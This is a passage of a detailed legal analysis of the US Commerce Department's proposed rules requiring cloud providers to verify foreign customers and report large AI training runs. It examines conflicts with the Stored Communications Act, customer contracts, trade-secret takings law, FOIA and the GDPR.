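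The coalition relied on *Hikvision USA v. FCC*, which a federal appeals court had decided a few weeks before the comments were due. The court upheld a ban on certain Chinese video equipment but sent back the agency's definition of "critical infrastructure" because it was too broad and gave companies no comprehensible guidance. It is reasonable to expect a similar outcome for the cloud rule, since a court could have accepted Commerce's authority over rented computing and still told it to define the service properly. A rule limited to large clusters of AI chips would avoid most of these disputes because it would exclude services such as blogging platforms, which nobody uses to train frontier models.

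### Whether identity checks would work

The evidence most awkward for Commerce came from the government's own advisers. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of senior executives from communications and technology companies, reported on foreign abuse of American internet infrastructure in September 2023. As quoted by i2Coalition, the committee concluded that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" such abuse. Attackers could use stolen identities, work through compromised machines, or move to providers abroad. The committee also expected the market in fraudulent identities to grow, so the checks might do "more harm than good", and it warned of friction with allies.

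The coalition went too far in concluding that the rule had no rational basis. The committee's members come from industries that would bear the cost of such checks. The committee also acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies comparing ways to tell domestic abusers from foreign ones, so its prediction had the same weakness as the government's. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the APA does not generally require an agency to commission empirical studies before it acts. An agency may make a reasonable prediction from imperfect evidence, but it may not ignore contrary evidence on an important point. A final cloud rule would therefore have had to explain why Commerce disagreed with the president's own advisers.

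The committee's evidence that identity checks fail against small, disposable accounts does not show that they would fail against the few accounts able to train a frontier model. The committee reported a month before Biden signed Order 14110, and it examined the checks that Trump's 2021 order had proposed. A criminal who needs one server for an afternoon can use a stolen credit card and disappear, but a customer who wants thousands of advanced chips for two months will usually have to negotiate a contract and pay a very large bill, which makes a false identity much harder to maintain. A determined government could still use shell companies and foreign data centres.

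### What a check would cost

Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. i2Coalition countered with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a review took between 31 and 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. On those figures, Commerce underestimated the cost of a check by a factor of about 13 to 115.

Banks are a poor comparison. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for managing such reviews and so benefits when they look expensive. The 31 to 210 days are presumably elapsed time, much of it spent waiting for documents, whereas Commerce's 20 minutes are working time. The staffing figures also suggest complicated cases. Nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 people on this work, and most completed only 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, or at most eight per employee. A bank may need to investigate the source of a corporate client's wealth and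 the purpose of its transactions, and the cloud rule required neither. Elsewhere in the same filing, the coalition itself doubted that financial know-your-customer rules were a useful model for the internet.

Still, Commerce's number is hard to believe as an estimate of the whole burden. The department expected each provider to handle between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year and to spend 330 hours on its identification program. A thousand checks at 20 minutes each would take up all 330 hours, leaving no time to build the system, trace beneficial owners or keep the records current. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a program.

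The number of accounts matters even more than the price of each check. At $39 each, a provider that runs 1,000 checks a year would pay $39,000, while a web-hosting company with a million new accounts would pay $39 million. Whether that company had to pay at all would depend on what Commerce meant by "predefined", so neither side could produce a reliable total until Commerce settled the definition. If the duty covered only customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, even the banks' highest figure of $4,500 would be negligible beside the bill for the chips.

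## Checking the rule against the Stored Communications Act

A federal agency cannot use a regulation to require what an act of Congress forbids, unless another statute gives it that power. Trade associations argued that the cloud rule conflicted with the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986, which limits when a company that stores or processes other people's data may give their records or files to the government. The cloud rule would have made providers send customer records to Commerce within 15 days of a covered transaction, without a subpoena or court order.

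### What the Act forbids

The SCA applies to two kinds of business. An electronic communication service, such as an email company, lets users send and receive messages. *18 USC 2711* defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over a network. It also defines "governmental entity" to include every department or agency of the United States, so the term covers Commerce.

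Section 2702 of title 18, which covers voluntary disclosure, bars a provider from knowingly divulging "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber" or customer to any governmental entity unless an exception applies (paragraph (a)(3), in FindLaw's text). Section 2703 lets a governmental entity require a customer record "only when" it uses one of the listed procedures. If the cloud rule conflicted with the Act, Commerce would be demanding records it had no right to demand, and any provider that complied would also break the law.

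The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, which is the text of section 2703, sets out a ladder of procedures:

- For basic subscriber information, such as a name, address or payment method, the government needs a subpoena. It can be a grand jury subpoena, a trial subpoena, or an administrative subpoena "authorized by a Federal or State statute", which an agency issues itself.
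- For any other record about a customer, the government needs a court order under section 2703(d), a warrant or the customer's consent. To get the order, it must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the record is relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.
- For the content of communications, the government generally needs a warrant. The text also lets it obtain content from a remote computing service with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer first. Investigators have largely stopped relying on that option since 2010, when a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email.

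### BSA's argument

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, set out the conflict in its comments on the cloud rule. It began with the foreign customer's account data, including the time of each access. Section 2703 classes almost all of these details as basic subscriber information, which includes session times, temporarily assigned network addresses and any "subscriber number or identity". BSA argued that a provider could disclose them only in answer to a subpoena.

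BSA did not take a position on whether the details of the training run (the estimated number of operations, the dates, the training practices and the customer's cybersecurity practices) were content. The Act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. BSA argued that Commerce would need a warrant for any detail that met this definition and a court order for any that did not. Commerce's follow-up questions would raise the same problem.

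BSA also reviewed the Act's exceptions and found none that seemed to allow routine reports to an agency. Its summary omits the option of obtaining content by subpoena with notice to the customer, but this does not help Commerce, because the cloud rule provided for neither subpoenas nor customer notice.

Most of the items fit one category better than the others:

| Item in the cloud rule's report | Likely category under the Act | What Commerce would need |
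|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment and contact details, IP addresses and access times | Basic subscriber information | Subpoena |
| Dates of the run and model of chip | Other customer record, with some overlap with subscriber information | Court order, or perhaps a subpoena |
| Estimated number of operations | Other customer record | Court order |
| Security policies and past incidents | Other customer record, or content if the provider learned of them from the customer's files | Court order or warrant |
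| Answers to follow-up questions | Depends on the question | Anything from a subpoena to a warrant |

The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* makes the same objection in one sentence. The council represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, including some cloud providers. It argues that cloud providers are remote computing services, that the SCA bars them from disclosing customer records without legal process, and that the exceptions are "not relevant here". It also cites the Act as an example of the laws and contracts that require providers to limit their collection and retention of personal data. That overstates the SCA, which restricts disclosure but doesn't limit what providers collect or keep.

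Because of this difference, most of the cloud rule's customer identification program avoids conflict with the SCA. Providers would have kept customers' details themselves, and investigators could have obtained them by subpoena, as the SCA envisages. In their annual certifications to Commerce, providers would have had to give the number of customers and a general description of them, but not their names. However, because resellers are also customers, one duty does raise the same problem as the training reports. A provider with evidence that a foreign reseller was failing to prevent abuse would have had to report the activity to the authorities.

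### Whether the Act covers rented AI chips

Congress defined "remote computing service" with businesses much like today's cloud providers in mind. The Senate committee's 1986 report described hospitals and banks that sent their data to outside companies for processing. Renting out AI chips is the same business on a far larger scale. Courts have refused to extend the definition to companies that, unlike cloud providers, use computers to sell something other than storage and processing. In 2005, for example, a federal court in New York held that taking bookings online did not make the airline JetBlue a remote computing service.

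The words "to the public" could exclude some very large clusters. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company that let a contractor use its internal email system was not serving the public. A firm that builds a data centre for a single AI developer under a negotiated contract might argue that it doesn't serve the public either. That argument would be harder to make if the firm also rented machines to anyone who can pay. A landlord that supplies only the building and electricity for a developer's own chips provides no computing service.

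The Act also protects foreign customers. Section 2703(h) lets a provider challenge some demands for content on the ground that the customer is not a US person and lives abroad, which implies that the Act covers such customers. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Act protected an Indian citizen's emails in an account with an American provider.

### Whether a count of operations is a customer record

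The Act covers any "record or other information pertaining to" a customer, which easily includes an estimate of the compute in one customer's training run. Commerce could have argued that the number of operations describes the provider's machines rather than the customer, because a provider can measure how hard its chips are working without opening anyone's files. But an estimate for one customer's run would still pertain to that customer.

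An appeals court has already rejected a narrower reading of the SCA. In 2011 Puerto Rico passed a law against the criminal use of anonymous prepaid phones. Sellers had to register each buyer's name and address, along with the phone's number and identifying details, with the telecommunications regulator. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued, and Puerto Rico argued that the SCA protected only records connected with particular communications, such as call logs. Torruella (2014), in *CTIA*, wrote for a unanimous court that the text was "abundantly clear" and protected even a name and address. The court upheld an order blocking the law.

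The Puerto Rico measure closely resembles the cloud rule. Both tried to stop criminals from using a service anonymously, and both required companies to report customers to a regulator by a fixed deadline. The court in the Puerto Rico case applied the Act to a regulator, which suggests that Commerce cannot ignore section 2703. The U.S. Department of Justice's description of the section might suggest otherwise, because its manual on obtaining electronic evidence uses the phrase "a code of criminal procedure" for law enforcement officers.

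But the case concerned a local law, which had to give way to a federal one under the Constitution. A federal regulation would instead be tested under the APA, under which courts set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law". A court would reach the same result unless IEEPA or the DPA authorised the disclosure.

BSA's other suggestion, that training details may be content, is weak when applied to a count of operations. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), a federal appeals court held that content means the message a person intended to convey, not information about the message that a system generates while handling it. A chip's meter reading is system-generated information of this kind. The argument is stronger for a capability assessment. Section 2702 protects communications that a customer sends to a provider for processing, as well as material "created by means of computer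 processing" of them. Congress wrote those words in 1986, but they describe model weights quite well, because a training run creates the weights by processing data that the customer uploaded. The protection applies if the provider may access the material only to supply storage or processing. A provider that examined a customer's weights and reported what the model could do would probably divulge content.

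Totals such as the number of AI chips a provider owns, or the compute it sold in a quarter, are the easiest figures to defend because they disclose no record about a particular customer. Even then, the provider might face an argument over whether the figures were anonymous enough. Boston required home-rental platforms to report each month on the location of each listing and the number of nights it was occupied, but not hosts' names. Airbnb still challenged the requirement under the SCA (*Airbnb, Inc. v. City of Bos*, U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2019). A reported training run of 10^26 operations might identify the customer even without a name, because so few customers train frontier models.

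If the count is a customer record, the Act makes it harder to obtain than the customer's name. Until 1994 the government could get any customer record with a subpoena. Congress then limited subpoenas to basic details to prevent "fishing expeditions" by law enforcement, according to the House committee report that Torruella quotes. Commerce could not simply apply for court orders instead, because each order requires an ongoing criminal investigation and training a large model is not a crime. The Act therefore gives a regulator no ordinary procedure for demanding usage data, even though policymakers tend to regard it as the least intrusive thing to ask for.

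Commerce could try to fit usage data into the list of basic details, which includes session times and "types of service utilized". Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At about 990 teraFLOP per second each, the chips could perform at most 1.03 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in Order 14110. A subpoena could plausibly cover the type of chip and the rental period, but the list does not mention the number of chips, which Commerce would need to calculate the total. A court might accept that a 20,000-chip cluster is a "type of service" if the provider sold it as a distinct product, though no court appears to have considered the question.

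The US Chamber of Commerce's proposed compromise has the same difficulty. In the Chamber's comments, Voci (2024) asked the administration to explain how the reports could comply with the SCA, and proposed that providers report only the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure a foreign customer was using. That would keep sensitive details about training and security out of the report, but the amount of compute is still a record that requires a court order. i2Coalition's proposal to let providers rely on customers' certifications has a similar limit, because the provider would still send the report even if the certifications determined which runs it had to include.

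### Whether a reporting rule can serve as a subpoena

The SCA does not define "administrative subpoena". Commerce could therefore argue that a regulation under IEEPA or the DPA counts as one, since both statutes let the president compel people to supply information. This argument could at most justify collecting account data, because an administrative subpoena does not give access to the other records.

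The DPA's wording suggests that a reporting rule is not a subpoena. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which lists regulations and subpoenas separately. A subpoena requires particular records from a named recipient, who can normally object in court before paying any penalty, while a reporting rule applies to a whole industry indefinitely. Puerto Rico's law imposed a standing duty of that kind, and the court treated it as a demand made without a subpoena. Courts have also read other items on the Stored Communications Act's list strictly. In *FTC v. Netscape* (2000), a federal court in California held that "trial subpoena" did not include a subpoena the government had issued to gather evidence before trial.

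The same clause of the DPA plainly authorises real subpoenas, which suggests a lawful alternative. IEEPA is less explicit about subpoenas, but it gives broad power to demand reports and records, and the Treasury already uses that power to send what it calls administrative subpoenas in sanctions cases. Commerce could require providers to keep records on large foreign customers and then subpoena the few companies that rent out enough chips.

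Such a subpoena could probably cover many customers at once. According to Justia's summary of a 2018 California case, San Francisco issued an administrative subpoena for data on everyone who used the website HomeAway to rent out property in the city. The appeals court enforced it, holding that even if the SCA covered HomeAway, the city had used an authorised procedure. However, a subpoena for the names of all customers above a compute threshold would also reveal that each of them had passed it, which is usage data. Investigators often ask a provider who was using a certain IP address at a certain time, and the answer also reveals more than a name, so courts might accept a compute threshold on the same basis.

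The government could argue more boldly that it needs no subpoena because IEEPA overrides the SCA. IEEPA lets the president require reports from "any person", and section 2703(e) of the SCA protects a provider from lawsuits when it discloses information under a "statutory authorization". But that protection covers authorisations "under this chapter", which most naturally means the SCA's own procedures. Courts also usually let a later, more specific law control an earlier, general one. IEEPA dates from 1977, and Congress added the ban in section 2702(a)(3) in 2001, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*.

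Congress has also written exceptions when it wanted them. It added one in 2003 for reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and another in 2018 for certain orders from foreign governments, according to the notes. The SCA separately lets the FBI demand some records from communications companies by letter for national security purposes. In 2001 Congress added session times, temporary network addresses and payment details to the information available by subpoena, but it has not added compute.

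The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limits the government's access to bank records, but it expressly does not let banks withhold information that a federal statute or regulation requires them to report. The SCA has no such clause. Commerce borrowed customer identification from banking but has no equivalent of the provision that makes banks' routine reporting lawful. A court would therefore probably hold that Congress must amend the SCA before an agency can require routine reports of customers' usage, unless the customers consent. No court has ruled on the point, because the cloud rule never took effect.

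### Consent and emergencies

Consent is the most useful exception because it covers both subscriber information and usage records. Providers could add a contract term in which customers agree to the reports. A dispute over home rentals in New York suggests that this might work. In 2018 the city ordered rental platforms to hand over data about hosts every month and to obtain the hosts' consent, which hosts could give by continuing to use the site. The EFF, a digital rights group, filed a brief arguing that the collection violated the SCA. In January 2019 a federal judge blocked the ordinance on Fourth Amendment grounds but was not persuaded that the SCA claim was likely to succeed. The judge distinguished the ordinance from the Puerto Rico law, which had no consent provision, and noted that the platforms' privacy policies already warned hosts about disclosure to the authorities.

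That was only a preliminary ruling, and the platforms had not alleged facts showing that hosts would feel coerced. A cloud customer might have a better case if every American provider had to impose the same term and the customer had no realistic alternative. But a company that rents thousands of chips usually has lawyers and negotiates its contract, so its consent is easier to defend than that of a host renting out a spare room. Existing customers would need new terms, and some might prefer a foreign provider. The safest form of consent would be a separate, explicit agreement to a defined report, rather than a general warning in a privacy policy.

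The emergency exception is much narrower. A provider may disclose records if it believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. If a provider discovered that a customer was about to use a model to attack a hospital's computers, it could call the authorities. But the exception only permits disclosure, and it does not fit a routine report due within 15 days whether or not anyone is in danger. Another exception lets a provider disclose what is necessary to run its service or protect its own property. It might cover disclosures about a customer who was attacking the provider's network, but not about one who was training a model.

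Providers may also give customer records, though not content, to anyone outside government. An agency might try to have a private clearinghouse collect the reports and pass them on, but a court would probably look closely at who controlled the clearinghouse. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a private non-profit, was a governmental entity or agent under the Fourth Amendment because of its statutory role in receiving reports.

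### Why developers can report on themselves

The SCA restricts what a provider reveals about its customers, but it does not stop anyone from revealing facts about their own business. The developer reporting rule therefore avoids nearly all of the conflict. A developer that trains a model on its own chips is not acting as anyone's provider. If it rents the chips, it is the customer, and customers are free to disclose their own records. BSA relied on this difference when it suggested that foreign customers report their own compute to the government.

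Companies that both develop models and rent out chips would need to separate the two roles. Google or Microsoft could tell Commerce that it owned a cluster above 10^20 operations per second and used it to train its own model. If it rented that cluster to another developer, naming the tenant or describing the tenant's training run would raise the SCA problem again. Offering a chatbot or programming interface could also make a developer subject to the Act with respect to its users. Commerce could ask for the results of the company's own safety tests, but it would need to take more care in asking which users had tried to misuse the model.

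### The government's reply and the bills in Congress

Agencies normally answer such objections when they publish a final rule, but Commerce never published one. To answer BSA, Commerce would have had to do more than explain its authority under IEEPA, because the objection holds even if IEEPA otherwise supports the reports.

Two bills from 2026 are relevant, but neither would create an exception to the SCA for compute reports. The DPA Modernization Act would restrict the use of the DPA to collect sensitive personal information. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of restricted chips. The statute it would amend already lets Commerce issue subpoenas, so the bill could make it easier to obtain foreign customers' names. Commerce would still need consent or a change to the SCA to receive routine reports from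 providers on each customer's compute use.

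## Customer contracts, trade secrets and foreign data protection law

The SCA limits what a cloud provider may tell the government. Providers' contracts also promise customers confidentiality, because few businesses would put their most valuable data on rented machines if the owner could read it. In their comments on the cloud rule, trade associations said that the rule conflicted with these promises and called for information that providers had deliberately arranged not to have.

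### What the large providers promise

In section 1.4 of its customer agreement, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes its main promise, which is not to access or use a customer's content except to run the service or to comply with the law or "a binding order of a governmental body". AWS may disclose content to a government only when the law or such an order requires it. The full clause, reproduced on the terms-comparison site ConductAtlas, also commits AWS to tell the customer about the demand unless the law forbids it.

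The agreement defines content as what customers upload and the results they compute from it. This includes training data and trained weights but not account information such as names and billing details. This promise hardly applies to account or usage data, which made up most of the information requested under the cloud rule.

Lu describes the equivalent terms at Microsoft and Google as of 2025. Microsoft denied its staff access to customer data by default, and said that it built no backdoors into its products and gave no government its encryption keys. It answered government requests only with valid legal process, such as a subpoena or court order. Google's looser terms let the company process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, but also bound it to its own security measures, including encryption.

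### How encryption enforces the promises

Even a provider willing to break its contract cannot read encrypted data without the key. All three providers encrypt stored data, and AWS has done so automatically for new files in its main storage service since January 2023. Automatic encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it does much less to keep out the provider if the provider manages the keys. Customers can keep the provider out by holding the keys themselves.

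Data is also exposed during training, because ordinary chips cannot calculate with encrypted data. The machine has to decrypt the data in its memory, where someone who controls the machine could copy it. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect against this. The processor runs the customer's program in an isolated area that the provider's staff cannot enter. Before sending any data, the customer can have the hardware sign a statement of which software is running there, and release the decryption key only if it is the expected software. According to Lu, AWS's version limits maintenance engineers to a short list of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

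Lu concludes that providers may be unable to comply with demands for detailed information about training runs unless they build decryption tools or backdoors. This is true of customer content, at least for customers who have turned these protections on, but much less true of usage data, because the provider still assigns the machines and bills the customer.

The provider loses precision, because it can always calculate the maximum number of operations but needs data on how hard the chips worked, or the customer's word, to estimate the real figure. In the earlier example, 20,000 H100 chips rented for 60 days could perform at most 1.03 × 10^26 operations. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of their top speed, the run would come to about 4.1 × 10^25, well below the American threshold.

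### Whether a regulation can override the contract

BSA told Commerce that many providers' contracts bar them from looking at customer data except in narrow circumstances. This is weak as an argument about breach of contract. AWS's terms allow disclosure that the law requires, and Microsoft's data protection terms contain a similar exception. Even without such an exception, courts generally excuse a party from a promise if a later regulation makes keeping it illegal. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to override clauses that entitled creditors to payment in gold, and said that private contracts could not restrict Congress's constitutional powers.

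The Constitution does forbid states to impair contracts, so a state version of the cloud rule would face one more test. But customers who had agreed to legally required disclosure could hardly complain that the state had changed their bargain. (Whether they had also given up any constitutional privacy is a separate question, under the Fourth Amendment.)

The exception covers only disclosures that the law requires. If the cloud rule was invalid because it conflicted with the SCA, a provider that obeyed it might have broken its contract as well as the statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have counted "voluntary cooperation with law enforcement" in a provider's favour when deciding whether to exempt it from the identity checks, but a provider that handed over customer content to improve its chances could not say that the law had required the disclosure.

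AWS's promise to notify customers would cause less trouble, because the proposal did not make the reports secret. Commerce also expected identification programs to cover how providers notify customers about disclosures. Banks, by contrast, may not tell a customer that they have reported suspicious activity. Commerce might have wanted similar secrecy for a customer it suspected of training a model for cyberattacks, and AWS's terms allow for that secrecy too.

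Resellers have a better complaint. Companies that own servers often sell access through these firms, which find and bill the customers. i2Coalition said that resellers guard their customer information as a valuable asset and would suffer significant commercial harm if they had to share it with the provider. The draft required this in one case, when a foreign reseller's customer trained a covered model. The reseller had to send its report to the American provider, which then filed it with Commerce. The provider would learn the customer's name and payment details, and could try to win the business. Commerce could have avoided this by letting resellers file directly.

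### Facts that the provider never had

A valid regulation can override a promise not to look at a customer's files, but some of the facts that Commerce wanted were not in those files. BSA's main example was the duty to report past security incidents involving model weights or source code. A thief might have copied an earlier model from the customer's own office or another provider's servers before the customer rented the current provider's machines, and only the customer would know. The US-China Business Council thought customers were extremely unlikely to give a provider such information to pass on to the US government.

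The draft made little allowance for providers that did not know the answers. Every report had to include a response to each item about the customer and the training run, and the filer had to certify the report as "true, correct, and complete". A provider could perhaps have answered "unknown", but the text did not specify whether that counted as a response.

i2Coalition went further and said that providers could not even tell when a customer was training an AI model. They had no means of monitoring workloads across their networks of servers, it said, and they lacked staff who could judge whether a piece of software met Commerce's technical conditions. Most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses, and the claim is believable for a company that hosts thousands of websites. It is harder to accept for a company that has just rented out 20,000 linked AI chips, since few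 other uses need so many at once. Even so, a large customer might be running a finished model for millions of users. BSA, which favoured a compute threshold, admitted that providers cannot technically distinguish between the purposes for which customers use large amounts of compute.

| Item in the cloud rule's report | What a provider would normally know | With customer-held keys and confidential computing |
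|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and IP addresses | Most of it, unless a reseller holds the account | No change |
| Dates and chip model | Rental dates and chip model, but not always the dates of the run | No change |
| Number of operations | A maximum, and a better estimate if it measures how hard the chips work | The maximum, and perhaps less data for a better estimate |
| Policies protecting the weights | Security settings on its own service | Much the same |
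| Past thefts of weights or code | Incidents it detected on its own systems | Much the same |

Providers could have added a contract term requiring customers to supply the missing facts. BSA's alternative was for foreign customers to file the reports themselves, with the provider only checking that they had done so. That would solve the problem of providers not knowing the facts, but Commerce would have little power over a customer abroad that lied, apart from cutting off its access to American machines.

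BSA's arrangement also protects customers whose providers compete with them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop their own AI models. Under the draft, a foreign developer that answered its provider's questions about training dates and stolen weights could have been giving that information to a competitor before the government received any of it.

### What a report could reveal

Federal law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A developer's training plans could easily meet that test. Under the developer reporting rule, a notification due on 15 April would have included every covered activity planned until 15 October. A rival that saw the notification could estimate when the next model would appear and how much the developer was spending. A chip supplier could learn how badly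 the developer needed more machines.

Order 14110 asked for the location and total computing power of clusters, but clusters are less secret, since companies announce many of their data centres and a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. The follow-up questions were more sensitive. A description of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them, and red-team results could expose weaknesses that the developer had not yet fixed.

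Commerce did not dispute any of this. In the Federal Register (2024), it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The legal argument is therefore about what the government may do with trade secrets once it has them.

### The Monsanto case

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property of this kind. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, which it could not sell without registering them. A 1978 law then let the agency use one company's data when it assessed a competitor's product, and publish some of the health and safety results. Whether that was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

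- Before October 1972, the statute did not promise confidentiality. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep the data to itself, so there was no taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute let companies mark their trade secrets and guaranteed that the agency would neither publish them nor use them for a competitor without permission. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
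- After September 1978, Monsanto knew about the new conditions and chose to submit data anyway, in return for permission to sell its products. Again there was no taking.

The Court did not block the 1978 law. It left Monsanto to claim compensation.

Monsanto objected to what the agency did with the data after receiving it, so the case gives little support to a developer that objects to filing a confidential report. The case would help the developer far more if a later administration published the reports. Commerce promised confidentiality in its September proposal, before any company had filed under the rule, so developers would have been in roughly the position Monsanto was in between 1972 and 1978.

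Commerce might have tried to avoid the problem by warning developers in advance that it could publish their reports. The Court's reasoning in *Monsanto* about data submitted after 1978 seems to allow this, but it relied on a voluntary exchange for a valuable government benefit. A developer needs no federal permission to train a model, so it would get nothing in return for reporting. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend the *Monsanto* reasoning to raisin growers because selling raisins is not a special government benefit. A federal appeals court had already taken a similar view in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and claimed the power to publish them, which the court held was an unconstitutional taking. The AI developer xAI has since challenged a California law on public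 disclosure of training data under both the Takings Clause and the First Amendment.

### Promises of confidentiality

The developer reporting rule's promise of confidentiality came from section 705(d) of the DPA. According to the Federal Register text, the section bars the government from publishing or disclosing confidential information in survey answers "unless the President determines that its withholding is contrary to the national defense". Officials who wilfully violate this prohibition commit a crime.

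This exception gives the president wide discretion. A president who thought the public needed to know about a dangerous model could release the developer's test results and point out that the exception had been in the statute all along. The developer could reply that it had no choice but to submit them. *Monsanto* does not settle who would win. Commerce also conducts these surveys at the request of other bodies, including the Defense Department and NASA, so developers had reason to ask who else in the government would see their answers.

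IEEPA, the cloud rule's parent statute, offers no equivalent protection because it has no general confidentiality clause for reports. Providers and their customers would have relied mainly on the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority.

FOIA lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that companies show release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Training plans and red-team results that a developer has never published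 should meet that standard.

Three business groups still asked for more in October 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the reports "highly sensitive" and wanted them exempt from FOIA requests. CCIA, a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, wanted this stated explicitly in the rule. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information businesses, asked Commerce to clarify the point. Only Congress can create a FOIA exemption. But a clear statement in the rule would have had some legal value as an assurance of privacy, because the Court in *Argus Leader* did not decide whether information stays confidential without such an assurance.

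### Storage and leaks

None of these laws would stop a hacker, and even the quarterly notifications would have been worth stealing. The September proposal had companies email them to Commerce and left the method for answering the follow-up questions to later instructions.

CCIA asked for a safer channel than email and for the rule to describe the security protocols in detail. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information. It warned against the common practice of emailing an encrypted attachment and sending the password in a second email, since an intruder in the recipient's inbox would have both. It suggested a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software suppliers, with the data in an isolated system that restricts who can enter and what they can copy out.

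In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department would have received the reports. Together, the reports would have covered the plans and security measures of every leading American developer, making them a more attractive target than any one company's files.

Developers would also have little recourse after a theft. A taking normally requires a deliberate government act or its foreseeable result, and a break-in by a foreign state is hard to describe that way. Victims of the 2015 hack of federal personnel records sued under the Privacy Act, but that law protects individuals, not companies. It therefore made sense for CCIA and SIIA to ask Commerce to collect less information. SIIA wanted the questions limited to what the "national defense" purpose required, which would also have strengthened Commerce's claim to be acting under the DPA.

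### European data protection law

A US regulation can override a private contract, but a European court will not treat it as overriding European law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs information about identifiable people, allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The GDPR and the SCA affect different parts of the cloud rule. The SCA makes it harder for the government to obtain usage data than a customer's name. The GDPR covers the names of individual customers and owners, their contact details and the IP addresses from which they log in. It mostly doesn't apply to the number of operations in a company's training run, because that is not information about a person.

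Many European customers deal with a provider's European subsidiary. The cloud rule excluded foreign subsidiaries, but a subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity could still qualify as a foreign reseller. It would then have to identify its customers and send some of their details to the United States.

Three parts of the GDPR would cause difficulty:

- Under the principle of data minimisation, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a specified purpose.
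- A company needs a legal basis for using the data. Compliance with a legal obligation is one, but the obligation must come from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American regulation does not count.
- Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or agency to hand over personal data is not enforceable merely because the foreign authority issued it. It needs an international agreement behind it, such as a treaty on legal assistance, unless the company can justify the transfer under another part of the GDPR.

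A provider could argue that it had a legitimate interest in obeying American law. This is a recognised basis, but the interest must be weighed against the customer's rights. The provider could also rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which since 2023 has allowed certified American companies to receive personal data from Europe. The framework's principles allow for conflicting duties under US law. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the EU's highest court had struck down its predecessor in 2020 over American surveillance. A rule requiring providers to send customer details to a federal agency without a court order would give challengers a new argument against the framework.

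Commerce asked about the GDPR in 2021 and addressed the responses in one sentence of its 2024 proposal. It said it had tried to make the rule consistent with international obligations, "either because the specific information requested is not protected", or because the collection fell within "relevant exemptions". It did not name the information or the exemptions. This argument might justify requiring the number of operations in the training reports, but not a list of individual owners and their email addresses.

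The US-China Business Council warned that the rule might encourage other governments to require local storage of data, and that Chinese providers such as Huawei and Alibaba would gain customers. It cited a Mexican law that requires electronic payment firms to keep access to cloud providers from more than one jurisdiction. The council's members have an interest in looser rules, but the objection has some basis in existing foreign law. China already forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official approval.

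Cooperation between governments would remove much of the conflict. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but advised Commerce to delay the AI monitoring until allies had agreed to adopt complementary rules. BSA proposed that developers report compute to their home governments, which would then share the information. Washington would receive a French developer's report, if at all, from a government rather than from the developer's cloud provider. The EU already has part of such a system, because the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models that meet its 10^25 threshold.

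### Two years or 90 days

Commerce chose a two-year retention period for identity records so that investigators could identify who was behind an account that later came under suspicion. BSA wanted a maximum of 90 days. It argued that stored personal data attracts thieves, and that the longer period could cause friction with allies who value data minimisation. It also quoted guidance from Commerce's own National Institute of Standards and Technology that organisations should keep information only as long as they need it.

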